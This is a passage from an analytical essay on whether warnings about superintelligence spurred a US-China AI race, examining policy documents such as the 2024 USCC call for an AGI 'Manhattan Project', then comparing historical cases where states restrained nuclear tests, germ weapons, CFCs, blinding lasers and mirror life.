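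American policy also influenced the Chinese drafters. In October 2016, the Obama White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* and a national plan for AI research. The drafters noted that the major developed countries were hurrying out AI plans and policies, and treated this as a reason for China to act. China already had a three-year AI plan, which several agencies had issued in May 2016, five months before the American documents.

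The White House report also explained the idea of an intelligence explosion and the fear that people might be unable to understand or control the resulting machines, but it concluded that such long-term concerns "should have little impact on current policy." The research plan released with it called for work on keeping self-modifying AI safe, including ways to confine a system during testing. Anyone in Beijing who read both documents would have seen the warning about superintelligence along with the advice not to base policy on it.

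The 2017 plan is therefore poor evidence that warnings caused the race. Chinese officials wanted an AI strategy because a game-playing program had impressed them and a rival government had published a strategy of its own. Any American statements that encouraged them were mostly about research budgets.

### Beijing's later texts

The Chinese government released the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, three days after the White House published its own AI Action Plan. The Chinese plan describes AI as something for countries to share and proposes cooperation on standards, testing and emergencies. But it was written largely for foreign governments, and a state seeking influence abroad would be unlikely to tell them if it intended to dominate them.

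The five-year plans are a better guide to what Beijing wants its own officials to do. In October 2025, the Communist Party's Central Committee adopted proposals for the 2026–2030 plan. They call on the country to seize the "commanding heights" in applying AI to industry, and to improve the laws and ethical rules that govern AI. The competition they describe is over using AI in factories, laboratories and services. Transformer noted that the full plan mentions general AI only cautiously.

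The Chinese State Council's annual legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 included a draft AI law, but the 2025 plan dropped it. In November 2026, China's economic planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation and to set safety standards for the whole life cycle of an AI system, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). That month, an essay in the party journal Qiushi warned that AI might escape human constraints, a danger that the three Chinese texts in the table don't mention.

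### Traces of the people who gave warnings

People who worried about superintelligence helped write American policy. Jason Matheny, who had worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, was one of the 15 members of the National Security Commission on AI, which Eric Schmidt chaired. In its final report of March 2021, the commission warned that China could overtake the United States as the leader in AI within a decade. It recommended that the government double its spending on nonmilitary AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026.

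The report, which is more than 700 pages long, also includes a few sentences on more general AI. The commissioners thought leaps in capability were possible and might bring "new concerns and risks," and they asked the government to monitor progress and make sure that AI systems stayed aligned with the country's goals and values. So a mild version of the danger claim reached the final text, perhaps through Matheny, though other commissioners also knew the field. The report's case for spending doesn't depend on that claim.

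The Commerce Department justified the October 2022 chip controls by pointing to China's use of advanced computing for weapons, military planning and surveillance, and did not mention superintelligence. Matheny, whom WIRED connected with this policy, may have had a larger danger in mind. But an export rule needs a reason that fits the statute, and military use by a foreign state is a much safer legal justification than an intelligence explosion.

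The national security memorandum that President Biden signed in October 2024 contains the clearest traces of these warnings. It directed the AI Safety Institute, a new office in the Commerce Department, to arrange voluntary tests of the most capable models before companies released them. The tests were meant to check, among other things, whether a model could "autonomously carry out malicious behavior" or automate the development of other dangerous models. The institute's head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who ten years earlier had discussed Bostrom's book in Katja Grace's online reading group.

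The same memorandum told agencies to adopt AI quickly, so that the United States would not lose ground to its competitors, and made spying on American AI companies a priority for counterintelligence. Officials had evidently heard all three claims, and they responded by both speeding up and testing for danger. Biden's 2023 order on AI had done much the same a year earlier, with more emphasis on testing. This counts against the idea that officials cannot take in a warning about danger, and fits better with the view that they thought the danger was manageable.

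The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, says that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. It proposes more than 90 measures, including the removal of regulations, which is the bargain that Abiri criticizes. More surprisingly, it also acknowledges that nobody understands the inner workings of frontier AI very well, and it asks for research on interpretability and control, as safety researchers have for years. The plan's concern, however, is that unpredictable AI is hard to use in defense and other work where lives are at stake, so making AI more reliable would help win the race.

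### The 2024 call for an AGI program

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* contains the most explicit official proposal for a race. Its first recommendation asks Congress to fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission is a bipartisan body that advises Congress. Its 12 members approved the report unanimously and listed this recommendation among the ten most important of the report's 32.

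The proposal would give AI, cloud and data center companies multiyear government contracts. The secretary of defense would also assign AI equipment a "DX rating," which moves an order to the front of a supplier's queue. The commissioners defined AGI as AI at least as good as people in every cognitive domain, and added that it "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task." The first description fits AGI, but the second is close to superintelligence, which would be much harder to control. Congress would need to know which one it was paying for.

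The recommendation belongs to the chapter on emerging technologies. The commission writes there that leadership in AI could reshape the global balance of power. It cites an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that AI could add up to $4.4 trillion a year to the world economy, and describes how AI could help either country's military find targets and make decisions faster. These are arguments for being good at AI, but the chapter mentions AGI only in the recommendation itself. The commission doesn't estimate there when AGI might arrive, or explain why the first country to have it would gain a lasting advantage or why a government program would succeed sooner than the AI companies.

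The commission's other findings on China offer little support for the idea that it is racing to AGI. The commission found the United States ahead in advanced chips, computing power and AI models. Industry insiders told The New York Times in early 2024 that Chinese companies were at least a year behind in generative AI, and Alibaba's chairman put the gap at two years. By June 2024, however, analysts thought two Chinese models had roughly matched GPT-4 on some measures. The commission also reported that a Chinese regulator makes companies prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 questions to test whether a chatbot's answers are politically safe, and suggested that such censorship might hold Chinese models back.

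The military section relies mainly on a study of nearly 2,000 Chinese contracts awarded in 2020. Of these, 119 appeared to involve AI directly, and more than a third of those were for autonomous vehicles. The commission warned that the data were old and incomplete. A modern military would buy drones and intelligence software whether or not its government was thinking about AGI.

Jacob Helberg, a member of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission who also advised the chief executive of Palantir, went further in public. He told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI" (Tong, *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*). Nothing in the report supports that statement. In *Two Loops* (2026), the commission's own researchers later described a quite different strategy. In their account, Chinese companies release open models that are cheap to run, and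 factories that use them generate data that Chinese firms can use to improve their AI. China could build an advantage this way even if American controls kept it from training the largest models. The paper repeats the 2024 definition of AGI, but the strategy it describes doesn't require China to build AGI first.

The commission argued much more carefully for controls on cloud computing. It said a Chinese company can rent time on an advanced chip in another country without importing anything, so an export rule may not apply. iFlytek, a voice recognition company on an American blacklist, had rented access to Nvidia's A100 chips this way, and an Australian firm had set up a service with the newer H100 partly to serve Chinese customers. The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 addresses part of this problem. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), from the law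 firm Morrison Foerster, explains that the rule requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The argument for such a rule is based on ordinary rivalry and doesn't require a belief in AGI.

### Whether the commission had heard the danger claim

The commissioners' chapter has a page on government talks about the dangers of AI, covering the British AI safety summit of November 2023, which China attended, and a meeting of American and Chinese officials in Geneva in May 2024. The commissioners used these talks mainly as evidence about Beijing's sincerity, arguing that it had taken part only superficially while avoiding firm limits on military AI. They also reported that Chinese officials might be reluctant to let AI guide military decisions. The chapter does not discuss loss of control of AI as a problem for the American program.

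The commission relies heavily on Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in its pages on chips, models and military AI. A foundation concerned with catastrophic risks helped fund the center. One footnote cites Helen Toner, a researcher there who had served on OpenAI's board and has long worked on AI safety, and two colleagues, to support the point that a Chinese model with ten times as many parameters as GPT-3 was not necessarily better. Toner and her colleagues thought fear of China was exaggerated, and their article, "The Illusion of China's AI Prowess," argued that regulating AI would not cause America to lose its lead. The commission used their technical point but came to nearly the opposite conclusion about policy.

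Aschenbrenner's essay is the obvious candidate for a direct influence, but resemblance and timing are weak evidence when executives and investors were making similar arguments all over Washington. He also wanted the United States to reach AGI first and compared the effort to the Manhattan Project. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024) records the hearing behind the chapter, which Helberg opened on February 1, 2024. The essay appeared in June, and the commission kept its report up to date until October 11, so the idea of an AGI program could have entered the report during those four months.

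Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the program, explained to Axios (2025) that "AGI seems to be the direction that everyone is headed" and that he thought it critical for the United States to move first. He had told his colleagues to assume that China might surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to report that it was further ahead than expected. That assumption is a reasonable precaution against a hidden program, but no evidence could count against it. Air Force officers in the 1950s were also preparing for a surprise when they expected hundreds of Soviet missiles.

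In the same interview, Axios asked how the commission had considered the fear that people could lose control of AGI, and whether that fear was justified. Kuiken said he would rather the American government have this capability than the Chinese government. He added that there were "definitely risks along the way" that the country would have to confront. Randall Schriver, the commission's vice chair, said that complacency while China surged ahead would worry him more than a lack of regulation.

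This exchange is some of the best available evidence for the critics. Kuiken, an official who had called for a race, heard the warning about danger and didn't deny it. When asked whether anyone could control AGI, he explained who ought to own it. He may have thought harder about control than the condensed interview shows. He was also speaking three months after the report came out, so his answer shows how he handled the warning once he had committed himself, but not why he wanted the program in the first place.

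### Comparisons with the Manhattan Project

Officials and analysts had been comparing AI with the atomic bomb well before the commission did. In October 2024, Poneman (2024) wrote in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* that AGI, with its suggestion of runaway computers beyond human control, raised the prospect of an advance as important as the atomic bomb. He immediately added that China could tilt the balance of power in its favor if it overtook the United States. This is a clear example of the reasoning critics describe, in which AI's danger helps show how powerful it is, and that power becomes a reason to fear a rival. But Poneman also thought the AI competition was very different from the wartime race, because private companies were leading it and no government could now monopolize the technology.

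In February 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2." That November, President Trump's order launching the Genesis Mission compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The order directed the Department of Energy to connect its supercomputers and scientific data into a single platform, where researchers could train AI models and run AI agents to speed up discoveries. Despite the shared comparison, this differs from what the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission had proposed. The commission wanted a crash program to build AGI, which the order does not mention. The Genesis Mission mostly applies AI to energy, materials and other scientific problems.

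Others have drawn different lessons from the Manhattan Project. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* emphasizes the soldiers who built and guarded the secret cities, and proposes a similar role for the Army. The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) argues that the real lessons were about talent and steady research funding, and that China is now applying them better than the United States. Kuiken told Axios that the Manhattan Project, like the Apollo program, consisted of contracts with industry, so for him the comparison was at least partly about procurement. A politician who compares AI to the Manhattan Project may believe that AI will be a decisive weapon, or may just want a larger budget.

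Rebecca Gibbons, who writes on nuclear weapons, argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (War on the Rocks, September 2026) that nuclear analogies have displaced at least fifty other analogies for AI and are misdirecting AI policy. She examines safety, the Manhattan Project framing, and who controls the technology, and concludes that the US government needs time and space to deal with the threats from advanced AI.

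Gibbons finds the nuclear analogy useful for showing how much can depend on one person. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide almost alone to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. But the analogy fails to capture how the harm happens, because a nuclear strike would kill people within the hour, whereas a released model does its damage later, when others use it to attack infrastructure or design a pathogen. The public can also use and improve a released model, which has never been true of a nuclear weapon.

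Gibbons's examples also complicate the critics' case, because people who want to restrain AI compare it to nuclear weapons as much as those who want to build it. The 2023 extinction statement listed AI alongside nuclear war, and some who favor international control want a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. They chose the analogy because the bomb is the most familiar example of a technology that could destroy civilization. But it is also the most familiar example of a government winning a technological race, and they could not evoke one without the other. It is harder to say whether this changed any decision, since a politician looking for a historic American project would have thought of the Manhattan Project anyway.

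The historian Adam Tooze makes a related objection in Caixin's *不，人工智能竞赛不是当代的“曼哈顿计划”* ("No, the AI race is not today's 'Manhattan Project'", 2026). He thinks the White House's comparison creates urgency and drama but also reassures people, because it sanitizes the present danger. The bomb came from a government project, whereas AI grew out of the commercial logic behind search engines and advertising. On this view, the comparison may mislead officials more by suggesting that somebody in government is in charge of AI than by making AI seem powerful.

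### A count of words in twenty-five texts

In a study published in Revista de Estudios Sociales, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells counted how often certain themes appeared in 25 American texts, including press articles from CNN and The New York Times. They started with themes from securitization theory, added more after a first reading, and marked the passages in which each of the final thirty appeared. The theme "security" came up 1,367 times, "risk" 1,135 times, "militarization" 575 times and "adversary" 255 times.

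Researchers coded the documents to find out whether each treats AI as a threat or as a risk. A threat comes from a hostile opponent and makes exceptional measures urgent, while a risk is a more diffuse, future harm that officials respond to with monitoring and safety margins. In Biden's 2023 order, "regulation" made up about 20 percent of the codes and "militarization" under 2 percent. In the report of the National Security Commission on AI, the figures were about 3 percent and nearly 11 percent. "Militarization" made up almost 44 percent of the codes in a 2020 report on AI and national security by the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress.

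Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells attribute the difference mainly to institutions. The job of defense and security bodies is to look for enemies, while the Biden White House treated AI more as a matter for regulation. Most of the texts that focused on threats dated from Trump's first term, but there were too few documents to be sure whether the party in power also mattered. Most of the scientific organizations wrote about a danger to all of humanity.

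Their figures on which themes appeared together are more revealing about the dispute over warnings. Passages about catastrophe overlapped with "control" 41 times and with "regulation" 19 times, but never with "militarization." Passages about an adversary overlapped with "militarization" 18 times and with "regulation" only once. If American officials had been turning warnings of catastrophe into arguments for military AI, one would expect at least a few passages to contain both. In these texts, discussion of catastrophe was mostly separate from discussion of China.

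The sample is small, at twenty-five texts, and the researchers selected them partly for their relevance to security. The word "control" can refer to export controls as easily as to control over a machine. The count of 696 references to China is also uncertain, because the bibliography lists the security commission's short 2019 interim report, and so many references seem more likely to come from the much longer final report. The overlaps also can't rule out a slower kind of influence, in which an official reads about catastrophe in one document and writes about China in another. Poneman's paper, which was not in the sample, shows that the two themes can appear in the same paragraph.

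### Reasons that stay off the page

In official texts, people often give the reasons that suit their jobs. The US-China Commission is legally required to report on how economic relations with China affect American security. Its members could hardly have recommended an AGI program without mentioning China, even if they wanted one mainly for economic growth or because companies had asked for it. The unanimous vote is also hard to interpret, because a commissioner who cared most about Chinese batteries could have approved all 32 recommendations without thinking much about AGI.

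A document's failure to mention loss of control is just as hard to interpret. Officials may have thought the danger imaginary, or believed in it but expected the companies to deal with it. They may also have discussed it in secret. The commission puts some of what it learns from classified briefings in a classified annex, and Biden's memorandum also had one.

*US 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a New York audience in June 2026 that the "biggest risk" of AI was China getting ahead. Two days later, Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, compared AI to the spider that gave Spider-Man his powers, saying it could create a superhero or a supervillain and that America was the superhero. He was speaking at an event on export controls, where stressing the danger from China would naturally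 support his case. Both men described the danger as AI being in the wrong hands, rather than the technology itself. As with official texts, we can't tell from their words whether they had considered loss of control and rejected it, or had never taken it seriously enough to consider it.

Early drafts would be more helpful than finished texts. If an early draft of the AGI recommendation included a plan for controlling such a system, and someone removed it because it distracted from China, that would be direct evidence that officials accepted the claim that AGI would be powerful and set aside the claim that it would be dangerous. If no draft contained such a plan, the commissioners may have borrowed the idea of AGI from the companies without the warning that often comes with it.

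## Technologies that states restrained after warnings of danger

Between 1963 and 1995, after warnings of danger, Washington and Moscow agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the open air, to give up biological weapons, to cut production of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and not to use lasers designed to blind people. Such restraint would be rare if officials usually heard only the claim about a technology's power in a warning, as the critics argue. How far these cases count against the critics depends on what the warnings contained and how much the governments wanted what they gave up.

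### Fallout and the 1963 test ban

In March 1954 the United States exploded the Bravo hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll. According to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, its makers expected eight megatons and got about fifteen, roughly a thousand times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. Fallout sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and one crewman died. Within weeks Jawaharlal Nehru, the Indian prime minister, called for a halt to testing. In 1958 the American chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition signed by more than 9,000 scientists. One of their worries was strontium-90, a radioactive substance that collects in growing bones. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* notes that radioactive deposits were found in wheat and milk in the northern United States in 1959.

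Linus Pauling warned about fallout from nuclear tests, a by-product that was of no use to the people doing the tests. His warning could not have taught any government that hydrogen bombs were powerful, because every government already knew that.

In *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, Burr and Montford (2003) describe how the Atomic Energy Commission still denied that nuclear tests harmed anyone's health, while its own internal studies raised doubts. President Eisenhower wanted to stop testing, partly because, as he told his advisers, "everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers." The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, during the crisis over Berlin, and the United States and the Soviet Union then tested more than 200 weapons in two years.

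The three governments had been negotiating a ban on all tests, but they failed mainly because they could not agree on inspections. Instruments abroad could detect an explosion in the air, but a small one underground was hard to tell from an earthquake. Kennedy would accept five or six inspections a year on Soviet territory, and Khrushchev would allow no more than two or three. Khrushchev explained in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position." So in August 1963 the three governments banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but not underground. In his *Special Message to the Senate on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, Kennedy (1963) assured senators that the treaty covered "only those nuclear tests that we ourselves can police" and did not halt American nuclear progress.

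The treaty held among the states that signed it. France and China refused to sign and went on testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. Burr and Montford call the treaty a public health success but say it also helped the superpowers develop new weapons by making underground tests routine.

It is hard to say how much the warnings contributed to the treaty. The arms control scholars Robert Williams and Paul Viotti, quoted by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, call it "a direct response to growing public and scientific concern." Its terms fit that account, since it banned the tests that spread fallout and permitted the rest. But each side could also detect the banned tests from a distance, so the difficulty of inspecting for other tests would have produced much the same treaty. Kennedy also wanted to isolate China before it had a bomb. Still, the Joint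 Chiefs of Staff wanted to test "in all environments," and they would probably have got their way without the public alarm about fallout in milk and children's bones.

Kennedy also argued that testing without limits would help other countries more than the United States, because they could develop weapons more cheaply and quickly in the open air than underground. Experts made the same argument after President Trump threatened in late 2025 to resume testing, saying that other nations would follow and get a chance to catch up (Losey, 2025, *Experts*). Trump accused Russia and China of testing in secret, which both deny (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). Detection is still a problem sixty years later. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an American experiment with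 ordinary explosives that should make it easier to spot hidden underground tests.

### Germ weapons, given up and secretly kept

The United States began developing biological weapons during the Second World War. In secret trials over the Pacific in the 1960s, its military found that germs sprayed from an aircraft could infect animals many miles downwind. On November 25, 1969, President Nixon announced that the country would destroy these weapons and never use them, even in retaliation.

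Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, had pressed for the United States to give up biological weapons. He argued that they added little to a country that already had nuclear weapons, and that by continuing to perfect them the United States would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. Meselson, too, warned that the technology was powerful, but he used this as a reason to stop, because the power would go mostly to others.

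Nixon said publicly that biological weapons have "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences." In private, according to his speechwriter William Safire, he said the United States would answer any germ attack on it with nuclear weapons. Public opinion had also turned after a nerve gas test in Utah in 1968 apparently killed thousands of sheep. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the option of biological weapons, so giving it up was a sacrifice, but a small one for a president with thousands of nuclear warheads.

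In 1972 the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and dozens of other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, making and stockpiling biological weapons. The convention has no inspectors. Inspection would have been hard because a factory that grows microbes for vaccines looks much like one that grows them for weapons, and the Soviet Union would not have admitted inspectors anyway.

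The Soviet government then built the largest biological weapons program in history. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, which used civilian drug and vaccine research as its cover, and the whole program eventually employed tens of thousands of people. They prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people downwind. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and for years Meselson himself found their explanation plausible. Western governments learned the scale of the program only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the program had existed, and the US State Department still accuses Russia of having an offensive program.

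Part of this history fits the critics' argument. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading Soviet biochemist, persuaded the Soviet leadership in the early 1970s that the new molecular biology could produce much better weapons and that the country was behind in it. He combined a claim about power with a claim about rivalry, but he was promoting a weapons program, as the MAUD physicists had been, rather than urging restraint. Many Soviet officials also assumed that the Americans were lying when they said they had given up biological weapons. The retired American diplomat Raymond Garthoff later wrote that American intelligence had encouraged this belief by feeding Moscow false reports of a secret American program.

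Japan offers a better example of restraint drawing attention to a weapon. Shiro Ishii, the army doctor who ran Japan's germ warfare program in occupied China, reportedly argued around 1930 that biological weapons must be effective because governments had bothered to ban their use in the Geneva Protocol of 1925. Ishii was ambitious and might have found another argument without the ban. Still, he drew the same lesson from it that al-Qaeda's leaders later drew from American warnings, and he was speaking to a government.

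### A pause among biologists

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to the DNA of another. The Stanford biochemist Paul Berg had planned to put genes from a monkey virus that can cause tumors into a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and a colleague asked what would happen if the bacterium escaped. In July 1974 Berg and ten others published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments, including any that gave bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics. In the same letter, they wrote that the technique would probably help solve important problems in biology.

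As far as anyone knows, scientists complied. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar, a conference center in California. They decided that most of the work could go ahead in laboratories with precautions that matched the risk, but a few experiments should wait. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health turned this into rules for the research it funded, and it relaxed them within a few years as the experiments proved safer than many had feared. By 1978 scientists had made bacteria produce human insulin.

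The warning clearly caused the pause, since it came from the people who wanted to do the experiments. But they gave up only some months of work and could expect to resume. The pause also did not bind anyone outside the scientific community. The organizers left biological warfare off the agenda at Asilomar, and Biopreparat was already setting out to use the same methods for weapons.

### Refrigerants and the ozone layer

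Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In June 1974 two chemists at the University of California, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, calculated that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight would break them up and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light, so more people would get skin cancer. People already knew that CFCs were useful, so here too they learned only about a danger from the warning.

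The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but world production of CFCs recovered. In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was vanishing every spring. In September 1987, before researchers had firmly established that CFCs were responsible, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. They agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, and in the 1990s they agreed to phase them out completely.

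States have kept to the Montreal Protocol unusually well. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and they have eliminated about 99 percent of the chemicals it controls. Scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040 and over Antarctica by about 2066. When emissions of one banned CFC rose unexpectedly after 2012, monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions fell soon after scientists published the result.

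This success depended partly on substitutes that made restraint cheap, and the warning helped create those substitutes through the threat of regulation. DuPont, the largest producer, had largely stopped looking for substitutes around 1980, when it no longer expected strict rules, and started again in 1986, when rules looked likely. The US Environmental Protection Agency put the long-run cost to the country at about $21 billion and the benefit, mainly from fewer deaths from cancer, at more than $1 trillion even if the United States acted alone. With figures like those, a government has reason to act even if it doesn't trust its rival to do the same.

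CFCs are the clearest case of a warning causing restraint. If neither Molina and Rowland nor anyone else had found that CFCs could destroy ozone, nobody would have had a reason to stop making them.

### Blinding lasers and mirror life

By the early 1990s several armies were developing lasers that could permanently blind soldiers. The International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch campaigned against them, and in October 1995 governments agreed on a protocol that bans lasers designed for this purpose. It permits lasers that measure distance, guide bombs or temporarily dazzle. The United States canceled a laser rifle around the same time, and China, which had advertised a blinding laser to foreign buyers that year, later joined the ban. No army is known to have used such weapons much. The campaigners had described a weapon that worked, and governments still gave it up, but they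 lost little by doing so because their armies could still kill soldiers with rifles.

The warnings about mirror life are a better comparison with AI because mirror life doesn't exist yet. Many of life's molecules could exist in two forms, like left and right hands, but organisms use only one. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned that such a bacterium might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and that the natural predators of bacteria might be unable to eat it. Some of these scientists had earlier worked toward creating mirror life, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*.

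They were asking colleagues to give up something of modest but real value. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* explains that drugs made of mirror molecules might last longer in the body and provoke fewer immune reactions. The US National Science Foundation awarded two grants in 2019 for work toward mirror cells. Chemists can make mirror drugs without making a mirror organism, but the same skills bring such an organism closer. According to Ireland's *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026), the UN's scientific advisory board noted in March 2026 that laboratories had already built mirror enzymes that copy mirrored genetic material. Experts he cites think a full mirror cell is still 10 to 30 years away.

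Scientists and funders have so far held back from creating mirror life, but states have agreed on nothing. Ireland knows of no group now trying to build a mirror organism, and several American funders have refused to pay for one. Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* that governments had not set out any policy as of July 2026. In November, Nield (2026) wrote in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* that scientists may now have a way to detect mirror life if it ever appears.

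In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, RAND researchers Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) take seriously the possibility that warnings could backfire. They expect that someone who rejects the scientists' concerns, or believes mirror life would make a controllable weapon, might pursue it. They advise the United States to be very careful about statements that could spur competition, to work with China from the start, and to promise never to build mirror life even if it suspects that others are doing so. They also reject secrecy, because the materials and skills are available worldwide. Their advice differs from that of critics who would simply have people talk less about the danger.

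### Cases that few people remember

States may have held back from dangerous technologies more often than the famous treaties show. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), Matthijs Maas, who studies law and AI, lists technologies that states considered and then delayed or dropped. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up on radiological "death dust." Edward Teller's plan for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima was never carried out. States began or considered some 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs, and most ended without a weapon. Maas has since collected about 160 candidate cases, though he says many still need analysis.

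Maas thinks people underestimate restraint because weapons that were never built are easier to forget than those that exist. He also warns that people may decide in hindsight that an abandoned technology would never have worked, and that states would have raced for it if it had. That warning is fair, since it is circular to call a technology worthless because states gave it up. But his list also includes many technologies that states dropped because of cost, bureaucratic fights or changing tastes. He attributes the decline of early electric cars to a preference for the more "masculine" gasoline engine, although poor batteries surely contributed. The list shows that technologies aren't inevitable, but it is much weaker evidence that governments give them up because of warnings.

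AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, uses a stricter test. In its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, a case counts only if somebody could have expected to gain a great deal from a technology and held back because of harms that would fall on others. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, summarizes three studies by his colleague Jeffrey Heninger:

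- Spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth of that. Scientists and activists have prevented most of the research.
- Safety rules have raised the cost of building nuclear power plants in the United States about tenfold, and Italy banned nuclear power altogether.
- Researchers could probably have had COVID-19 vaccines more than a month earlier by deliberately infecting volunteers, but medical ethics boards rarely allow such trials.

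These sums are far larger than anything Nixon gave up. Korzekwa acknowledges the main weakness, which is that the gains would have gone to society at large. No single company or government could have kept most of the benefit of a cooler planet, so perhaps nobody was very tempted. A state that believes superintelligence would give it a decisive strategic advantage, however, would expect to keep nearly all of the gain.

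He found that until 2006 scientists published only one or two papers a year on cooling the planet in this way, because respectable researchers avoided the subject. Then Paul Crutzen, a prominent atmospheric scientist, wrote about it, and within two years the annual number had increased more than twentyfold. A taboo in a small field can be very effective, but one eminent person can end it. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* similarly argues that it is much easier to prevent an invention than to stop it from spreading.

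### What made restraint easier

Five conditions recur in these cases: the technology had little military or commercial value, people felt its harm at home, a substitute was available, others could verify compliance, and a rival was willing to stop too.

| Technology | Value given up | Harm felt at home | Substitute | Verification | Rival willing to stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear tests in the open air | Moderate | Yes, in milk and wheat | Underground tests | Good, from abroad | Soviet Union yes; China and France no |
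| Biological weapons | Low for a nuclear power | Only a risk | Nuclear weapons | Almost none | Soviet Union on paper only |
| Some gene-splicing experiments | A few months' work | Only a risk | Safer laboratories | Weak | Scientists yes; Soviet weapons program no |
| CFCs | Moderate, commercial | Yes, through skin cancer | Partly developed after the warning | Good, from the air itself | Yes, after concessions |
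| Blinding lasers | Low | No | Other weapons | Weak | Yes |
| Mirror life (no treaty yet) | Low so far | Only a risk | Ordinary biology and mirror drugs | Weak | Unknown |

No case has all five features in full, though CFCs come close. The most consistent feature is a substitute, since every agreement that states reached left them able to do most of what they had wanted by other means. Verification mattered most where states stood to gain from cheating. Governments could do without it for blinding lasers because a secret stock would not win a war, whereas smallpox kept in secret might kill millions.

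A substitute and a means of verification aren't always enough to make a state hold back. Members of Oppenheimer's committee pointed to both in arguing against the hydrogen bomb, but Truman went ahead once he heard that the Soviet Union could build it too.

The warnings contributed to restraint even when a technology was easy to give up. CFCs were easy to give up by 1990, but no one would have done so without the reason scientists supplied. Warnings seem to work only when a technology's owners can live without it. However, none of these successes involved telling a government that the technology would let it dominate every rival. Pauling, Molina and Rowland warned of side effects, Meselson described a weapon that would mainly help the weak, and the biologists at Asilomar promised better medicine. These cases therefore show that governments can act on warnings of danger, but they offer little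 evidence of what governments do when the same people also say the technology would bring great power.

### The five conditions and advanced AI

AI's commercial value is the biggest obstacle to restraining it. Maas notes in Verfassungsblog that states have found it easier to drop technologies that would take long, uncertain development and yield nothing profitable along the way, whereas AI companies can sell each generation of models to fund the next. Profit matters less to a government convinced that nobody could control superintelligence. States could also ban only the most dangerous systems, as they banned other nuclear tests in 1963 but kept underground ones. That boundary was easy to define, but for AI, as for mirror biology, somebody would have to decide which useful step goes too far.

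People would certainly feel the effects of losing control of AI at home. But fallout and ozone loss built up gradually, and scientists could measure strontium in bones and chlorine in the air while there was still time to act. By contrast, RAND's researchers fear that containment might become impossible as soon as the first mirror organism exists, and the same could be true of the first superintelligence. Smaller accidents may come first and alarm people. Korzekwa observes that opponents of nuclear power and of medical trials still cite disasters from decades ago. He adds that the public's response is hard to steer, since many people took Chernobyl as a reason to abolish nuclear power rather than to build safer reactors.

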